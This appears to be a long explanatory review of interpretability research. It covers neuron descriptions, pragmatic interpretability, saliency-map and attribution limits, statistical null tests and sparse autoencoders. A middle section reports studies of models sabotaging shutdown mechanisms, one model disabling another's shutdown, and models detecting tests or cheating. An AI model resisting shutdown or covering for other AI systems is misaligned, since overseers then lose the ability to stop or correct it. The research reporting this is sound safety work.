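On 10 November, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), using a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper first examined how many neuron activations the model needs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% on each run raised the model's average prediction error by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its top and bottom 3% of values, where short descriptions also worked best.

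They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** The team switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and substituted values guessed from the description. In the high-activation range, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that was repairable.
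- **Synthesis.** Agents used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these because random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "American states" would distinguish the passages that activate it from random ones nearly as well as the correct description would. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Wyoming would be harder. Synthesis is a better test because the description has to work on text that wasn't used to write it.

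An average score can also hide rare behaviour. One neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe responds to Colorado and, rarely, to "tornado". A description that mentioned only Colorado would score well despite missing the response to "tornado". That rare response could be the important one for someone looking for a hidden defect, which may appear on very few inputs.

A separate group, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), had already found support for the general idea. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features. This makes neurons a serious alternative for tracing circuits, though it does not show that each neuron has only one meaning.

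### What the critics dispute

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from calling it a major moment in scientific history to indifference. Potts had defended the field a year earlier, but *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant update. According to IBTimes UK, he also thinks that Cammarata defines "a single meaning" too loosely and that several of the example neurons still look polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things.

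Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, according to *Media Monitor*. That figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what makes a neuron fire without knowing what the network computes with it.

Nanda worries mainly about combinations of neurons. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The number of neurons in even a small model supports the concern. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200. Describing each one in 20 words would take about six million words, roughly ten times the length of *War and Peace*, and would still omit how the neurons interact. There are about 47 billion possible pairs.

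So tidy neurons would not be enough to refute the argument from complexity. But Cammarata, in a passage that thezvi quotes, thinks that size helps, because bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and each explanation constrains its neighbours, as in a crossword. He also expects AI agents to run the experiments, so nobody would have to read six million words. People would instead query a map made by machines, and would need some way to check it. Whether that counts as human understanding depends partly on the definition, but it would meet Sharkey and colleagues' standard if people could use the map to predict or control the model.

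Making each neuron respond to only one thing would not remove superposition everywhere either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several things, from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than an activation has dimensions. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all add their outputs to the same running total of 1,600 numbers, so their directions must overlap there even if each neuron responds to only one thing. Anyone who trains a probe on the running total still has to deal with interference.

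### What would count against each side

Defenders of complete understanding already accept some unwelcome evidence. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Olah has acknowledged that much of a network may be effectively unobservable "dark matter". Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also say that neurons would have proved the wrong unit of study if single neurons rarely had an identifiable role, if they responded strongly to mixtures that no short description covers, or if the descriptions were too vague to predict firing.

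Cammarata would count a neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of things as a counterexample, and he once thought he had found one. A neuron in a frontier language model responded to "pr", to web addresses in an encoded format, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words. A circuit in which later neurons recover a concept from several unrelated ones would be more damaging, but he says *Zoom In* failed to show one. According to *Media Monitor*, he also accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. Amodei will have been wrong about the pace if interpretability can't reliably detect most model problems by the end of 2027.

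Of the sceptics' challenges, Casper's is the easiest to meet in principle, because an interpretability tool that beat the alternatives on a real engineering problem would answer it. A paper Rudin co-authored already treats language models as a case where her preferred remedy is unavailable. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that practitioners find explanations useful, but say there is no clear empirical signal that the methods are improving.

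The argument from complexity is harder to test. Hendrycks and Hiscott base part of it on a record of disappointing methods, so a run of successes would weaken it. But an accurate account of one circuit, or of a million neurons taken individually, would not refute their main claim, which concerns the whole model. To refute that claim, researchers would need a description of a large model that people could use to predict its behaviour in untested situations.

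## The case for partial understanding tested on practical tasks

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped aiming for such a description. The team argues that researchers can do useful work with a highly incomplete understanding of a model, and that they easily fool themselves unless they measure progress on a practical task. Its main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well.

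The warning about self-deception comes from the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. In early 2024 the researchers tried to reconstruct activations more closely from fewer latents. Their scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score would let anyone do. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he learned little in those months and more once the team tried the technique on practical tasks. It was good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but it did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

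### Why the team changed course

Nanda's team thinks near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach. Larger sparse autoencoders keep finding concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. Switching off a component often gives an unclear result because other parts of the network compensate. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so an explanation of how the network produced one token covers only a small part of how it reached its answer.

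To the team, networks seem to contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Nearly all the field's successes concern the legible part. The team is willing to leave the rest unexplained, although it could contain something dangerous. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that no field of safety research should promise certainty that a model isn't deceptive, and that even moderately reliable detection would be very helpful. Wiblin pointed out that if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

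As models improved, the team also had more to study. Some models now detect when they are being tested or cheat at their tasks, which earlier models rarely did. Researchers can therefore try out methods on real examples of worrying behaviour.

The team thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good working on practical problems than on the older goal of reverse engineering. It doesn't want reverse engineering work to stop, and it can't rule out that this work would succeed with more time and money. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach, in a field that Nanda estimates at a couple of hundred people.

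In a companion post, Google DeepMind also admits that interpretability is weak on both completeness and precision. The team therefore avoids plans that depend on proving a model safe. It would rather gather evidence about one suspicious action, such as a model inserting a security flaw into important code. The goal is to establish whether the model was scheming or confused, because a developer would respond very differently in each case.

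### From a distant goal to a test

A focused project begins with a result that would help AGI go well, such as the ability to judge whether future models are safe. The researchers then choose a stepping stone towards it, which the team calls a North Star. One example is stopping models from behaving differently when they notice a test. Future models can't be measured yet, so the researchers pick a proxy task, in this case stopping a current model from behaving differently under test. A proxy task is good if success would persuade them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

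Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed roughly these steps in a project the team supervised. They wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. Their proxy task used data in which every example contained the cue, and they tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training.

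Exploratory projects start without a task. Researchers choose a setting that is likely to matter and follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. Then they look for a task that would test what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they move on or extend the project once, with a new deadline. The test can be as simple as predicting that a particular change will have a particular effect, but the effect can't be defined purely in interpretability terms. For example, showing that a latent affects the model and seems to represent "being tested" is weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model attempts blackmail.

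Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which works through problems in writing, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could also backtrack reasonably well when given the "Wait". This suggested that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

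In both kinds of project, researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, adding a steering vector, or starting the model's answer with words like "My secret plan is". They develop a new method only if the existing ones fail. The team once thought white-box methods were inherently more rigorous than black-box ones, but now thinks both can mislead.

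### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

The team's best example of starting simple is an investigation of models that seemed to resist being switched off. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had asked models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

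Nanda worried that this might be a real drive for self-preservation, though his manager thought the result was boring. A colleague read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up and found arguments that the model couldn't finish the problems if it shut down, or that the shutdown message might be the real puzzle.

The colleague hypothesized that Gemini didn't know which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tested this by varying the instructions and counting how often Gemini accepted shutdown immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

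| Version | Accepted shutdown immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| Same, but also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

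The 7% figure makes Gemini look less compliant than it was, because the team counted anything except immediate acceptance as a failure, including submitting answers early or looking at a file. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and by that measure Gemini complied in every run when told to allow shutdown.

The rise from 84% to 100% is also hard to interpret because the new prompt both put shutdown first and added an instruction to keep requesting problems. Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the clearer procedure. The last version in the table is cleaner evidence of a conflict between instructions, because it removed the conflict without adding the new wording.

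A perfect score doesn't rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted once in 1,000 runs on average would still get a perfect score more than a third of the time. The team accepts that Gemini may mildly prefer to stay on, and claims only that this environment provides little evidence that it does.

The investigation used no white-box methods. Applying them to a model of Gemini's size would have taken a lot of resources, and the team stopped once the simpler approach had worked. Nanda told Wiblin this was slightly embarrassing for the more sophisticated techniques. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough by itself, because written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. In a study Nanda had worked on, models gave contradictory answers when researchers reversed the order of two items in a question, and justified each answer without mentioning the order. In the shutdown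 case, the team drew a hypothesis from the written reasoning and tested it with prompt experiments.

### How far the explanation extends

Later results from Palisade are less reassuring. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

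Nanda's team had already tried some of Palisade's clearer prompts and found them less effective than its own. It concluded that models are very sensitive to wording, which counts against a strong survival drive. This is reasonable for Gemini, but if researchers call every prompt that fails ambiguous, no result could refute the "ambiguous instructions" explanation. A fairer test is to give other models the wording that worked on Gemini. It worked on o3 and o4-mini, but Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted. Nanda's team suggests that such models may be drawn to anything resembling a coding puzzle, but it couldn't check this because the models are closed.

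A commenter on the shutdown post thought the team had explained away the worrying part. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it stays on, so a model that blocks shutdown to finish its maths is already reasoning in the way safety researchers fear. A clearer prompt fixes one instance of this but doesn't change the reasoning. A team member replied that a goal set by a prompt is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task, because a developer can override a prompted goal, for example by writing in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that shutdown always comes first. However, Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

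Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of a goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out such language, and Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interaction. Pressure to finish a task doesn't obviously explain the second result, so the finding about the maths problems may not apply to other kinds of shutdown resistance.

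### Objections to judging research by tasks

Researchers who optimise a proxy may stop making progress on the goal it stands for, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an otherwise favourable review, argues that this risk affects the whole framework.

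The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace the proxy when it does. That helps, but researchers then have to judge whether a proxy is still good, and the proxy was meant to reduce their reliance on their own judgement. The shutdown case is a fairly weak proxy by the team's own standard. Gemini wrote down why it resisted, whereas a scheming model might not, so success here is little evidence that the same approach would expose one. The team calls the case a first attempt at an easier problem.

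In the comments on the pragmatic post, one critic objected to planning for impact on much the same grounds as Bau. The critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, while considering only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah, who had suggested the shutdown investigation, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

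Famous successes can't settle this, just as Potts's list of fields that turned out to be useful couldn't. The Newton and Darwin example is a stronger objection to choosing topics by their expected impact than to testing the results. Darwin could not have shown that his theory would be useful within ten years, but he could have made predictions that might fail, which is all the simplest proxy task requires. The team agrees that undirected exploration may produce the biggest breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its case for more practical work rests on the belief that researchers already favour curiosity-driven projects because they enjoy them.

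*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects that the programme won't be able to keep both of its measures of success for long: whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, and whether a safety metric improved. It argues that white-box research takes more effort than black-box methods but has to compete with them on the metric, so the projects that survive will be those that did best on the metric, whether or not researchers learned anything from them.

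The team replies that a task can test understanding directly. If researchers claim that a single direction in the activations controls refusal, they can predict that removing it will make the model answer harmful requests, then check. The claim doesn't need to outperform another method. But stopping when simple methods succeed does have the effect the blog post warns about. The shutdown investigation explained Gemini's behaviour, but researchers learned nothing from it about the computation behind that behaviour. A developer deciding whether to raise an alarm doesn't need to know this, but someone trying to understand the next model might, because that model may not write its reasons down.

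### Exploring first at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic also does practical work, but uses tasks differently. According to the pragmatic post's description, which Lindsey helped with, the team picks an interesting question and tries whatever seems promising until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

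One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the direction along which the model's activations varied most seemed to represent the Assistant. That gave them something to test, such as whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to trick into misbehaving without making it less capable. Nanda's team admits that the project might have gone nowhere had it started from a proxy task. A strict two-week limit, even with one two-week extension, could also have ended it too soon.

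Researchers can sometimes do harm by using a task to guide their work. Lindsey's team steered a model away from recognising tests so that a safety evaluation could measure how the model would otherwise behave. If they had searched for the steering vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they would have spoiled the measurement.

Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser rules because it is often among the first to study the internals of a new frontier model, when there is plenty to find, and because it has excellent taste in choosing what to pursue. Outsiders can easily tell whether a group has early access to models, but its taste is harder to assess in advance, and researchers months into a fruitless project may be just as confident that their taste is good.

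## Can an explanation look convincing and be wrong?

Confidence in an explanation is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. Researchers found early evidence of this in feature attribution. For an image, the attribution scores form a picture called a saliency map, and a map that highlights the bird in a photo of a bird is easy to believe.

### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the gradient, the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in a feature. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the score of feature *j* is

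gradient_j = ∂f(x)/∂x_j

The gradient can miss important features. If a classifier already gives a probability near 1 that a photo shows a bird, a small change to any pixel may barely change the output, so even the pixels that produced the high probability can get scores near zero.

Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input *b*, such as a black image, and averaging the gradients along a straight line from *b* to *x*:

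IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Here the features are the players. The method adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far the output moves when feature *j* arrives:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, *p* is the number of features, *S* ranges over every set of features without *j*, and *v(S)* is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their real values and the rest take baseline values. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP, the most popular tool, usually estimates the sum from a sample of them.

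Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by multiplying their income by the square of their credit history, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant with 1 on both scores 1. The baseline is an applicant with 0 on both.

| Method | Income | Credit history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Every number in the table is correct. Integrated gradients raises both features together, and credit history gets more of the attribution because the model squares it. The Shapley method switches the features on one at a time. Either feature alone leaves the score at zero, so the two get equal shares. An applicant who asks which feature mattered more will get a different answer from each method.

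### Maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. The researchers replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer back to the input. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained that learning should have changed drastically.

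| Method | Map after the weights were randomised |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| GradCAM (uses gradients at the last convolutional layer) | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation (discards negative gradients) | Barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM (multiplies the previous two) | Barely changed |
| Integrated gradients | Still looked like the bird, but with scrambled signs |

The guided methods behaved much like an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in an image without using any model. Integrated gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the outline of the bird remains visible even if the gradients are noise. Someone who looked only at the strength of each score could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation, although the network no longer recognised birds.

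In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result depends on the images. The researchers put two objects in each picture and trained networks to recognise only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. This is a good defence of guided backpropagation, which may be sensitive to the model when a picture contains more than one object. Judging maps by eye is still unreliable, since a map of a picture with a single object can look right simply because there is little else to highlight.

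The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing it proves little, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. Researchers still use it to screen new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps changed substantially when the team randomised the weights.

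### Correct scores and wrong conclusions

A score can depend on the model and still mislead the person who reads it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. Consider two models with one feature each:

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The models *f* and *g* both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, a complete method therefore has to give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 1 the slope of *f* is 1 and the slope of *g* is −1. If *x* is an applicant's savings, saving slightly more would help under *f* and hurt under *g*, and the applicant can't work out which from the score.

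*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model just adds up separate functions of the features, the method gives each feature the score it would get alone.

The proof relies on how freely a neural network can bend. Someone could fix any behaviour they like near the input, then raise or lower the network's output around the baseline. The score measures the gap between the two places, so it can take any value while the behaviour near the input stays the same. It follows that, for any rule that infers the behaviour from the score,

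specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule has at least a 70% chance of recognising each model in which extra savings help, then it has no more than a 30% chance of recognising some of the models in which extra savings hurt. A coin weighted to land on "help" 70% of the time would do as well.

This is a worst-case result, and the models for which the rule fails might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also measured average performance. In a family of very simple curves, the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong for between 25% and 50% of models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets and tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much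 better on tabular data. Every method was close to guessing on images, but that test was harsh because it used single pixels, and one pixel probably matters little to a classifier.

In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the survival measure. They may have been right, but a Shapley value near zero doesn't establish that a rule has no effect.

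As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature and rerunning the model. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and a developer wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values would detect such a shift about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Checking ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially as more features are added. The method therefore works well for a specific question, but it is impractical for testing every combination of words in a long prompt.

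Defenders can fairly reply that SHAP computes what it is supposed to, and that the mistake is in what people infer from it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) takes this view but also proves another limit. When two features are closely correlated, such as income and house value, one model can rely more on income while an equally accurate one relies more on house value. No ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once. A lender that retrains its model may find that the main reason for rejections has switched from income to house value, even though its decisions have hardly changed.

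*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models for which SHAP scores are misleading, and raises the concern that SHAP keeps gaining users anyway. It notes that some researchers suggest having domain experts check the scores. That would mostly test whether the scores are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested so many places that some matched the timing of the photographs by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

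*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a worse form of the problem that made a dead salmon appear to show brain activity in a scan. Researchers have used saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches to produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues proved that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can generally find a match in random networks too. A standard statistical correction removed the salmon's apparent brain activity. The same correction would remove the weakest results from a language model with random weights, but not an effect that is large compared with chance and no larger than the effect in a random network.

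The paper's experiments show how much the comparison matters. The team trained linear probes on two small language models, BERT and Pythia-160M, and on 100 randomised copies of each.

| What the probe had to predict | Compared with naive guessing | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Each word's part of speech (BERT) | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers do better |
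| Where a named place is (Pythia) | Every layer does better | The final layers do better |

A probe can probably separate good reviews from bad ones even in a random network, because the network still gives the word "terrible" its own list of numbers. The probe's success on BERT therefore can't show that training put the information there. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead over its random copies grew in later layers, though not enough to pass the test.

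The experiment on places repeats one by Gurnee and Tegmark, who looked for signs that language models contain a model of the world. The team kept Pythia's learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. So Pythia's trained layers seem to build up some knowledge of geography, but a researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited them with much that was already in the embeddings.

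The test itself is simple. Researchers choose a null hypothesis, meaning a dull alternative that could also account for the finding, and build *B* networks in which it is true. Then they apply the same method to all of them and calculate

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, which just passes the usual 5% threshold.

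### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* wants researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view an explanation *e* is a simplified stand-in for the network, and its job is to answer a specified range of questions about it. A question might be what the network would output if someone forced a certain activation to zero. The error of the explanation is

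L(e) = average over questions *q* of D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers can try only some of the questions on some of the inputs, so they should report a margin of error, as a pollster would. If even the best explanation has a large error, they were looking for the wrong kind of explanation.

Two or more explanations can also tie for the smallest possible error. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, and more data of the same kind won't solve it. The invented neuron that fired for doctors or for men was a small example, and the paper gives another that you can check by hand. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit search switches off every component it leaves out of the circuit.

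| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the only circuit that also matches the network in the last two columns. If a developer found the circuit containing only A and deleted A to remove an unwanted behaviour, B would still produce it.

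### Forty-five thousand explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit a trained network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It was small enough that they could try every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. That made about 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. All of these matches had passed a causal test, in which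 the researchers changed the neurons and checked that the output changed as it should under that algorithm.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because they separately count circuits that differ only by a superfluous connection and copies of the same algorithm in different locations. But even two different algorithms that both pass every test are a problem for anyone who wants to know which one the network uses.

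Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

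These are all toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink at scale, but think that anyone who believes this should show why. That seems fair, since the problem was worse in the larger networks among those they could test.

### Whether one explanation is enough

Some researchers answer that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Makelov and colleagues warned that one method could produce its effects through pathways that are normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that the method's explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model. Similarly, two standard formulations of mechanics in physics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

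The reply works when rival explanations predict the same result for everything the user will do. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, but the circuits with only A and only B predict different results when someone deletes A. A developer could use either circuit to predict the network's output on familiar inputs, but couldn't treat them as interchangeable when trying to remove a behaviour.

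Others expect better methods to solve these problems one by one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are statistical precautions called by other names. Someone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm has even more reason to care about identifiability, because the evidence has to single that algorithm out.

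### Checks that researchers can run now

A careful study can already address most of these doubts.

| Doubt | Check |
|---|---|
| The method would find this in any network | Apply it to at least 20 networks with random weights |
| The information was already in the input | Keep the embeddings and randomise the later layers |
| The probe would fit any labels | Shuffle the labels and train it again |
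| The result depends on the sample | Resample the prompts and report the spread |
| Another explanation fits equally well | Force individual components to new values, and report every explanation that survives |
| The score doesn't answer the question | Change the feature and rerun the model |

Few of these checks take much compute. None requires retraining the model under study, and several either need only one extra run per comparison or reuse saved activations. Exploratory work can skip them, since its purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

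Choosing the comparison still takes judgement. Beating a fully random network is easy, and a partly trained copy of the same model is often harder to beat. A check also supports only the claim it tests. A probe that beats every random network is still evidence only that the information is present. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often draw causal conclusions that their evidence doesn't justify.

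Searching for rival explanations is the hardest check to carry out. In the network with A and B, two interventions were enough to expose the wrong circuits because the duplicate pathway was visible in advance. In a large model, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody yet knows how to choose the interventions that would reveal them.

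## Do sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses?

Rival explanations are a particular problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because many different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations. If training produces the wrong set, researchers who label those features and experiment on them will learn about the SAE rather than the model.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a longer list *z*, with one number per latent, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*:

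z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The *W* terms are matrices of learned weights and the *b* terms are learned constants. The function σ sets most of the numbers in *z* to zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so apart from the constant, ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its latent fires. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

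averaged over hundreds of millions of activations or more. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activity of the latents. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking *z* and lengthening the directions, without making anything sparser. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the *k* largest numbers in *z* and sets the rest to zero.

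The usual score for reconstruction is

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always guesses the mean.

The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers label the latents after training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure. They showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a latent most strongly and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the latent. Half of them did, and the label's score is the accuracy of these predictions. A low score could mean that the description is poor or that the latent is hard to interpret, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*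 points out that this procedure mixes the two. A high score may be too generous, because the passages that don't activate the latent are random and so may be easy to rule out even with a vague description. Goodfire's 95% detection result also used random passages as the non-activating examples.

### What scaling achieved

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model and found latents including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. They hoped that this dictionary of latents would list the model's own concepts, so that researchers could see when each one was active. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Gao's team at OpenAI did similar work on GPT-4.

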